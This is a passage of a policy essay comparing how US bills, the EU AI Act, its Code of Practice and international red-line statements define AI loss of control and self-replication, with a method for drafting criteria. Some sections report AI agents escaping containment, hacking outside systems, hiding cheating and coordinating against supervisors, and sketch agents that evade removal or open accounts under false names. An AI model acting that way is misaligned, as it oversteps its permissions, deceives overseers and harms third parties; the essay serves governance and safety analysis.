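Dropping the condition was an improvement, because the escaped model with 10,000 copies now counts. But the phrase can still be read strictly, so that a developer loses control when it can no longer stop a model, or as S. 2938 would read it, so that control is lost whenever a model breaks a rule. A company that wants to report little will choose the first reading, and one that fears a fine may choose the second. Differences between their reports would then reflect legal interpretation more than differences between their models.

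The bill also changes California's wording on weapons. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and refers instead to "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer might argue that anything an open model can explain is publicly available, since anybody can download the model. A separate exclusion for information seems to address this argument, because it exempts only what people can find in "a source other than a foundation model". Using those words in the weapons provision too would close the gap. A developer could then no longer excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's earlier release, as it could under Meta's "uniquely enable".

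Under a third definition, mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Many people would want a safety law to be stricter than that, and a developer that expects great benefits from its product could justify almost any risk. Independent assessors would review the mitigation, which helps, but they would apply the same test.

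### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An official in the Commerce Department could raise that number by regulation but not lower it, and the department would have to decide at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

Raising the threshold can be sensible, because a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper and a law aimed at a handful of companies can end up covering dozens. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer two years from now can match today's 10^26-operation model with a ninth of the computing, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The official could then see that models far below the threshold had become dangerous but would have no power to cover them.

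The bill requires the official to set the threshold where it best includes the models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, so an official who follows this instruction could arrive at a number that the bill's previous paragraph forbids.

S. 2938 also restricts changes, but in both directions. The Energy Secretary could propose any new definition of a covered system, and Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This process is slow, but it allows a lower computing threshold or a definition that doesn't use computing.

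The power to raise thresholds also applies to the monetary ones. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. A "very large" one, whose safeguards independent assessors would review, must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion training a model in secret and sold nothing would be neither large nor very large. It would not have to publish a safety framework, even though outsiders would know less about it then than after it began selling.

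### Where the bills stand

Only the two state laws have passed. S. 2938 went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced. Cappelletti gives the Sanders bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The FRONTIER Act started with more support, becoming H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

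Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the original, now has a revised version without Obernolte as a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from early December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

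Unlike the Sanders bill, the SAFE AI Act would address self-improvement by letting a federal testing center require companies to keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Officials could set and revise the limits as measurements improved, so Congress wouldn't have to find a phrase that distinguishes dangerous self-improvement from the learning a spam filter does. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the approach requires a good deal of trust in the testing center.

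Any of the federal bills that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to fix the wording.

### Applying the texts to the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside organizations' systems. These incidents are a good check on the definitions, because most people would expect a law about loss of control to cover them.

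More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

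In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, so they attacked real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

The table assumes that all the models were above the relevant computing thresholds and that nobody was physically hurt.

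| Text | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | What follows if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, loss-of-control scenario | Yes | Yes | Testers include it in their data |
| S. 2938, scheming behavior | Yes | No | Same |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, precursor traits | Yes | Probably | The system is illegal |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Probably | Arguable | Report within 72 hours |
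| SB 53 | Arguable, as deception only | No | Report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably as in California | Probably not | Report within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Depends on "loss of control" | It is a critical safety incident |

A spam filter can also meet the two definitions that clearly cover both companies' cases in the first row and probably cover those in the third. These definitions give the right result here because they are so broad, not because they distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

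Whether one clause of the 2025 RAISE bill would apply depends on what the models' users had asked for. OpenAI's agents were violating instructions, so their behavior clearly went beyond any request. Anthropic's testers had asked for break-ins, but only into simulated targets, so a lawyer could argue either way. Another clause covered a "critical failure" of technical controls, which fits the faulty test setup. In both cases a regulator would still have to show that the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A thousand agents coordinating against their supervisors is strong evidence of that risk, while a misconfigured test is weaker evidence about the model.

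None of these cases counts as a loss of control under California's law, because none meets its injury condition. OpenAI's case might still count as deception, because the agents hid what they were doing. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this exercise was about security. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to judge. Anthropic's models deceived nobody, so a developer would not have to include a model that openly broke into a real company's systems in any incident report.

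Under any sensible reading of the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI lost control of its agents, since it didn't know for almost two weeks what they had done. Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of its models because it could have stopped them at any time, though the owners of the systems the models broke into might disagree.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containment in the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). One possible wording is "a frontier model enters or alters a computer system without its owner's permission, and no user or developer asked it to enter that system". This would cover both companies' cases without requiring an injury, and it would exclude the spam filter, the French-speaking chatbot and the bruised ankle. It would not cover a model that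 sabotages its own developer from inside systems it has permission to use, which would need a separate clause.

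## Definitions in European law and international red-line proposals

The European Union's AI Act has a wider scope than the American texts. It covers everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as the most advanced models, so it has to define "AI system" to separate AI from other software. A system must meet all of the definition's conditions, but most of them exclude almost nothing.

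### Seven conditions for an AI system

Under the Act, an AI system is "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much ordinary software each element would exclude by itself.

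| Element | How the Commission reads it | Software it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | None |
| Varying autonomy | Produces an output that no person specified exactly | Only fully manual controls |
| Possible adaptiveness | Can keep learning in use, but doesn't have to | None |
| Objectives | Has stated goals, or goals that its behavior implies | Almost none |
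| Inference | Uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | Programs that only follow rules people wrote |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence | Can affect physical objects or digital spaces | Almost none |

A pocket calculator meets the autonomy element, because a system can meet it by working out an output from input that a person enters by hand.

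Whether a system counts as AI under the Act therefore depends almost entirely on whether it performs inference. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes inference as including the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and excludes systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons". Under this description, simple statistical software seems to count as AI.

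Suppose an ice cream shop sells 100 cones on a day when it is 20°C, 150 at 25°C and 200 at 30°C. A spreadsheet can fit a straight line to these figures:

cones = 10 × temperature − 100

It then predicts 180 cones at 28°C. The program, not a person, derived the 10 and the 100 from the data, using a method known since the early nineteenth century. The prediction influences a physical environment if the owner orders more ice cream because of it. The spreadsheet therefore meets all seven elements.

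### The Commission's list of exclusions

The Commission approved a draft of its guidelines in February 2025, just after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers, and simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. They also exclude programs that speed up established mathematical methods and programs that use "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules.

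Few people would want an AI law to cover linear or logistic regression, two standard ways of fitting a formula to data, but the European Commission's reason for excluding them is open to objection. The Commission accepts that these methods can infer, yet it excludes them because they don't go beyond "basic data processing", which it describes as involving no learning at any stage. Fitting a line means learning its slope and intercept from data, so it doesn't match that description.

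The sentence about regression is also ambiguous, because it could exclude every regression model or only software that speeds up regression calculations. The difference matters to banks, which often use logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, because the Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The Commission suggests that many years of use are a sign that a system is basic. But spam filters that learn from labeled mail have been common for more than twenty years, and the Commission uses one as an example of an AI system in its guidelines. The chess exclusion has a similar problem, because the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mainly on search.

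The exclusion for simple prediction covers every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt a large neural network that is no better than a crude average at picking out welfare claimants for fraud checks. Poor performance is a strange reason to exempt a prediction system, since a bad one can do more harm than a good one.

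Listing exclusions is a reasonable way to fix a definition when the listed systems can't cause the harm that the law addresses. The Pentagon could safely exempt mines from an extra review of autonomous weapons because other rules cover mines. The Commission's list excludes methods, and even a simple method can do serious damage. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme averaged people's yearly income across the year and used the averages to demand repayment of welfare benefits, creating unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Under the Commission's guidelines, that calculation would probably count as basic data processing and be excluded.

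A broad definition is also better because wrongly excluding a system does more harm than wrongly including one. The Commission notes that the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems, because duties depend on what people use a system for. Wrongly counting the ice cream spreadsheet as AI would therefore have almost no effect on its owner, while wrongly excluding a credit-scoring model would remove every safeguard the Act provides for high-risk AI. It would be better for the definition to cover almost all software and for the Act to exclude harmless cases by their use.

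The list gives small firms some reassurance. Because it isn't law, the Commission can revise it easily, but firms can't fully rely on it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

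The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares models with one another and doesn't set a level of danger. GPT-2 would arguably have qualified in 2019, when it was among the best language models but struggled to keep a story consistent. A future model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra might not qualify if newer models were much more capable.

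The presumption at 10^25 training operations works in the opposite way, because the number stays fixed while the frontier moves. The independent chairs of the Code of Practice for these models, which explains how developers can comply, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the compute threshold might soon stop fitting that group. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The AI Act lets it lower the number as well as raise it, whereas the American FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

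According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. This argument has to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

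Placing the burden of proof on the company, which knows its model best, is a good way to deal with trivial satisfiers. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a failed training run could show that the resulting model is useless.

For a model below the threshold, such as the small Qwen model in Palisade's experiment, the Commission would have to notice it and make a case for designating it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The official criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of compute. A small model would look harmless on all three, so the case would have to rest on later criteria, such as test results and the number of users.

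A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

### What the Code of Practice does with self-replication

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. One is the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". Others include evading human oversight, automating AI research and recognizing evaluations. The chapter also lists ten propensities, including "lawlessness", colluding with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having goals changed.

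Many of these entries have trivial satisfiers. A program that edits its own settings file modifies its environment, and an app that reads text aloud processes "multiple modalities", which is also on the list. This breadth does little harm because no entry triggers a duty by itself. Developers use the lists as prompts when working out how their models might cause harm. The same breadth is a serious fault in the Sanders bill, which treats similar traits as grounds for a ban.

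In a separate step, the Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication and deception among its possible causes. This description doesn't require injury, so it covers an escaped model that California's law would miss. It also excludes a chatbot that answers in the wrong language, if its operator can still correct it.

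For each of these four risks, the company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Because each company writes its own thresholds, one company could set a tier at copying weights to a prepared server, another company could set it at surviving for a month against active defenders, and both could say they had followed the Code.

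Samwald and colleagues close some familiar loopholes. Testers must consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, and they must match the elicitation skill of likely attackers. "Model" also includes versions without safeguards. Signatories agree to resolve doubts about the lists in good faith, according to how likely and severe the harm is. That instruction would exclude the settings file without a longer definition.

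Under one weaker exemption, a model needs none of the Code's protections against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two models, and a model can be worse than an open model at most things but better at virology.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The rules for high-risk uses, where the definition of an AI system matters most, have been delayed until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

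The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

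### The Beijing statement

Some scientists want international limits, usually called red lines, that no developer may cross. An early set came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the line on replication, under which no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The full text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The addition covers a model that designs its successor, which the phrase "modifies itself" would not cover.

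The rest of the line is too broad, because it arguably covers spam filters that learn from incoming mail or start extra copies of themselves. It can also miss a dangerous agent whose human accomplice provides both approval and assistance.

The phrase "approval and assistance" is ambiguous. Palisade's researchers approved the Qwen chain but didn't help it along the way, so whether it crossed the self-replication red line depends on whether a system must be able to do without both or only one. The Fudan researchers nevertheless announced that their systems had crossed the line.

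The World Economic Forum (2025) uses the shorter phrase "unauthorized self-replication". This excludes the spam filter, whose owner wants the extra copies, but a drafter would still have to specify whose authorization counts, because someone who steals a model and tells it to spread has in one sense authorized it.

IDAIS puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. This requirement, like the companies' "cannot rule out" standard, needs a cut-off for how much doubt is acceptable.

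### The Global Call

In September 2025 a much larger group issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The campaign doesn't endorse any specific lines and leaves the hardest part, defining them, to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it attract signatures, much as an if-then commitment attracts people who disagree about when a danger will arrive. Participants at a follow-up meeting in Athens discussed possible lines and came up with seven areas, from manipulation to critical infrastructure. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that the specific lines had notable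 support but not full consensus.

The campaign's examples include both uses and behaviors, and the uses are generally easier to define. For example, a ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons would not require measuring the system's intelligence, because even a very simple program with that authority would be dangerous. A red line on behavior, such as a ban on releasing agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", requires someone to test what the agent can do and decide how much disruption counts.

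### Do red lines turn into arguments about definitions?

In *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, written in early 2026, David Manheim argues that developers have already crossed most plausible red lines. In his account, companies release a new capability, and people then argue about whether it counts. For example, early proposals treated an AI acting independently online as an obvious danger, but such agents are now a standard product, and people now argue about which permissions they should have. The debate over the Fudan result was likewise about which definition of replication should apply, with little discussion of what anyone should do differently.

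The example of online agents is persuasive, but some of Manheim's other examples are weaker. He treats Claude Opus 4.6's top marks on Anthropic's saturated autonomy tests as evidence that AI is far past the replication line, but saturated tests can't show that. He also thinks models became able to help novices with chemical weapons long ago. A commenter disputes this, arguing that the main obstacles are equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its chemical weapons plant in the early 1990s.

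Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim uses as an example, replied that past failure is a reason to define lines better and agree on them. He points out that people still commit murder, yet nobody concludes that criminal law is unnecessary. He also defines a red line differently, as a rule for developers, such as a compute limit or required safety tests, rather than as the disaster itself.

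Manheim answered that he supports red lines that "have force behind them", and von Wendt agreed that red lines need enforcement above all. They still disagree about unenforced lines. Von Wendt thinks that even ignoring or redrawing a line sends a signal, while Manheim thinks it leads people to expect the next line to fail too.

Von Wendt's version would avoid many of the disputes Manheim describes, because an inspector can more easily check whether a company ran a required test than whether its model can "improve itself". But a limit on compute would still be only a proxy, and loose wording would do more harm if the rule were enforced, as in the Sanders bill.

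### The negotiations in late 2026

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. On September 23, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

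In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even if they meet that deadline, the framework will come almost a year later than the Global Call proposed. The EU is also seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Uuk reports that officials hope the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make the US more likely to agree.

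The United States and China have made a deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions only briefly. Reporting incidents is a more modest aim than banning capabilities, but it still requires a shared definition of an incident, and even the American texts do not share one.

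## How to write and check a criterion

Someone drafting a shared definition of an AI incident faces much the same decisions as someone drafting a company threshold or a red line. Taking the decisions in this order saves rewriting:

1. Name the harm and the path by which an AI system would cause it.
2. State the effect that matters, rather than one technique for producing it.
3. Fix the setting: the software around the model, its money and computers, how much help people may give it, and the baseline for comparison.
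4. Choose a margin, so that duties begin before the danger does.
5. Say what evidence settles the question, and who decides.
6. List example systems that must count and others that must not.
7. Set a date for reviewing the wording.

### Does the harm justify a criterion?

In 2024 Karnofsky proposed five requirements for a good "tripwire", his word for the capability in the "if" part of an if-then commitment. The capability must have a plausible path to serious harm. Reducing the risk must be hard, because a company can adopt an easy fix now without waiting for a threshold. The possible damage must be very large, which Karnofsky puts at a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The wording must guide the design of a decisive test. Finally, the capability must be one that could arrive fairly soon.

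The damage test rules out some alarming capabilities because it accounts for how people would respond. In Karnofsky's example, AI could help criminals commit fraud on a huge scale, but the first cases might lead banks to spend more on detection before losses reached that scale.

None of Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires is self-replication. It easily passes the last test, since Palisade's agents have already spread between weakly defended machines, but the damage test is harder. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 attack whose malware spread by itself, caused $10 billion in damage, so spreading software can be ruinous without AI. A replication criterion is worth having only if an AI agent would add something, most likely the ability to adapt when defenders respond. The drafter should therefore measure how long the agents survive.

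### What a legal definition needs

A legal definition has further requirements to meet. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six, based on European and American legal principles and good legislative practice. The definition shouldn't cover cases that don't need regulation (trivial satisfiers) or leave out cases that do (escaping systems). It should be precise enough to give a clear answer and understandable to people without expert knowledge. People should be able to apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to remain useful as technology advances.

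Schuett judges that definitions based on capabilities meet the last four requirements and fail the first two. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but they pose very different risks. He rates capabilities as precise because a system often either has one or doesn't. This is true of moving objects, but much less true of "significantly" helping a novice. His sample definition of recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", arguably covers the echo filter in a phone.

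Schuett suggests combining several elements in one definition. For example, a rule might apply only to facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained on labeled examples (supervised learning). Each element excludes some harmless cases but also creates a loophole. Police could avoid this rule by buying a system trained by another method.

### Testing the wording on real systems

Listing examples is the easiest way to check a draft. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on bad proxies, describes a 2011 Nevada law on driverless cars. The law covered vehicles that use artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this technically included cars with automatic collision avoidance, which was already common in new models.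 The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. If the drafters had listed a few ordinary new cars as examples the law must not cover, they would probably have found the mistake before the vote.

The same article describes the opposite failure, a definition that was too narrow. A 1992 American law put royalties on digital music recorders, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled that the player wasn't covered, while admitting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The law's drafters could have listed a computer that copies a song under "must count", even though they couldn't have been expected to list an MP3 player.

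The examples should stay in the final text so that people applying the criterion can compare a new system with systems whose status is settled.

### Redrafting "can create a copy of itself"

Suppose the feared harm is that AI agents keep spreading and working after people try to switch them off. Six cases can test each version of a criterion:

- A simple worm spreads through one known software flaw and can't do anything else.
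- A model copies itself to a second machine that its owner has set aside for it, and the owner can turn off both.
- An agent breaks into computers, installs its model there, and looks for new flaws when defenders fix the old ones.
- An agent opens accounts with several AI providers under false names, runs many sessions of a hosted model, and replaces any that the providers close.
- An agent behaves like the one that breaks in, except that it waits once for an accomplice to approve the plan.
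- A model does everything the break-in agent does when testers try it in a sealed network, but has never done it anywhere else.

The worm and the permitted copy shouldn't count, but the other four should. A worm can do harm, but computer crime law already deals with it, and duties meant for AI developers would add little. Each row of the table adds one condition to the row above.

| Version | Simple worm | Permitted copy | Break-in agent | Hosted agent | One approval | Never used |
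|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1. "can create a copy of itself" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Add "an AI system" | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Add "on computers it has no permission to use" | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Add "without human intervention" | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
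| 5. Add "and has done so outside a test" | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

The first two additions each remove a harmless case. The permission condition also makes it easier to argue that the hosted agent doesn't count, because it pays for its accounts. The last two additions remove only dangerous cases, and version 5 misses three of the four systems it was meant to catch. Both sound responsible, and a committee could easily accept them to make the text look less sweeping.

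A drafter can use the list of harmless systems to decide when to stop adding conditions. If a proposed condition doesn't exclude any system on the list, whoever proposed it should name a harmless system that it would exclude. For "without human intervention", that might be a hacking tool that needs an expert operator. A limit on the hours of human help would also exclude that tool.

More conditions won't bring the hosted agent back, because the trouble lies in the original words "a copy of itself". It is better to start again from the effect:

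> A system counts if it can keep AI agents working toward a set goal for 30 days while a competent security team tries to remove them and blocks their ways of spreading. The agents may use any model and any computers. The system gets the best scaffold its developer has, $10,000, and up to ten hours of help from people without specialist skills.

| Case | Does it count? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
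| Simple worm | No | "AI agents" |
| Permitted copy | No | "tries to remove them" |
| Break-in agent | Yes, if it lasts 30 days | "blocks their ways of spreading" |
| Hosted agent | Yes, if it lasts 30 days | "any model and any computers" |
| One approval | Yes, if it lasts 30 days | "up to ten hours of help" |
| Never used | Yes, if it lasts 30 days in the test | "can" |

The criterion still needs the words "AI agents", because simple worms can also last a long time. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on many computers years later despite an organized effort to remove it. The nearest thing to a trivial satisfier is now a worm with a small language model attached and a long list of prepared break-in methods. It might survive while defenders worked through the list. A drafter could add this kind of worm to the examples that must not count, or accept an occasional false alarm.

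The criterion still misses some dangerous systems, such as an agent that needs a week of an expert's time or one that does all its damage on the first day. The second belongs in a separate criterion for cyberattacks, because a criterion with a one-day period would also cover much weaker systems.

This criterion has no baseline because agents that nobody can remove for a month are a problem regardless of what other software can do. But a criterion about a model helping people needs one. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case to distinguish a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. The drafter should name the people being helped and the tools they would have without the model, as of a fixed year.

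### The test behind the words

The redraft must also meet Karnofsky's requirement that the wording guide a decisive test. He calls such a test a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within about a year. An early precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

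For replication, the limit eval could be a sealed network of several hundred machines, with imitation cloud providers and a hired security team working against the agents for 30 days. A model that passed might still fail on the real internet, but testers would have no harder test to give it. Karnofsky argues that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

Testers would not need to run the full limit eval on most models. They can instead use any smaller task that a model would have to manage to pass it, such as getting a new account after a provider closes the old one. Failing that task is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too.

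### What each added condition costs

Even when every condition in a criterion is fairly good, a long list of them can miss a lot. Suppose each of four conditions holds for 90% of dangerous systems. If the conditions are independent, meaning that failing one tells you nothing about whether a system fails another, the share of dangerous systems that meets all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

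If each of the four conditions also holds for half of harmless systems, only about 6% of those systems (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) meet all four. Requiring all four therefore removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses a third of the dangerous systems. Combining the same conditions differently gives different results.

| A system counts if it meets | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems included |
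|---|---:|---:|
| One condition, used alone | 90% | 50% |
| All four conditions | 66% | 6% |
| Any three of the four | 95% | 31% |
| Both of the first pair, or both of the second | 96% | 44% |
| Any one of the four | 99.99% | 94% |

If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, changing "all four" to "any three" catches about 29 more dangerous systems and causes 225 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous system is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

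Real conditions are rarely independent. Two may measure nearly the same skill, like "can break into computers" and "can exploit software flaws". A system that fails one will usually fail the other, so the second condition excludes few additional systems, dangerous or harmless. If all four conditions missed exactly the same dangerous systems, together they would still catch 90% of all dangerous systems.

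Dangerous systems can instead fail different conditions, for example because one agent has an accomplice, another has a rich backer, and a third runs on a hosted model. If no dangerous system failed more than one condition, the four together would catch only 60% of them. In the replication table, the later conditions do remove different dangerous cases.

Percentages are no guide when a developer is trying to avoid meeting a criterion, because the developer needs to fail only one condition and will choose the easiest one.

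### Joining conditions with "or"

Whether a definition joins its conditions with "or" or "and" changes which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of California's vetoed bill SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance condition would have covered efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version dropped that condition and required the computing to also cost more than $100 million. Both additions were meant to keep the definition from becoming outdated, but the performance condition widened it to avoid missing dangerous models, while the cost condition narrowed it to avoid covering cheap ones.

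Alternative conditions work well when several separate paths lead to the same harm. Each condition must make sense alone, because a system that meets a single loose one meets the whole definition. The drafter should look for the simplest system that meets each condition, and then for a dangerous system that meets none of them.

### A low threshold for scrutiny and a high one for restriction

A drafter can set two thresholds for the same capability. The lower one triggers only closer scrutiny, serving as a first filter like the compute thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos defend. The higher one triggers restrictions.

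The distance between the two depends on how much warning the developer needs. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and testers check for the capability every three months. In the worst case, nine months pass between the last clean test and the day the safeguards are ready. If survival time doubled every 3.6 months, as the length of software tasks that models can finish recently has, it would grow by a factor of

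2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

If the danger level is 30 days, the warning level would then be 30 ÷ 5.7, or a little over five days. Nobody has measured how fast survival time grows, so a cautious drafter might choose three days. Raman and colleagues want margins that allow for uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards, and they argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data.

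The lower threshold could then be "survives three days in at least one of 60 attempts". If all 60 fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate. Running the attempts in parallel would take three days. If the threshold were crossed, the developer would have to give outside testers access, secure the weights and start building the remaining safeguards. The 30-day threshold would restrict release once the developer could no longer show that the chance of success was below a stated figure, such as 5%.

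The lower threshold is a first filter, so it should be easy to meet. One way to widen it is to add "or was trained with more than 10^25 operations".

### Precise rules and broad standards

In the redraft, "30 days" is a rule and "a competent security team" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is set: lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or regulator sets a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

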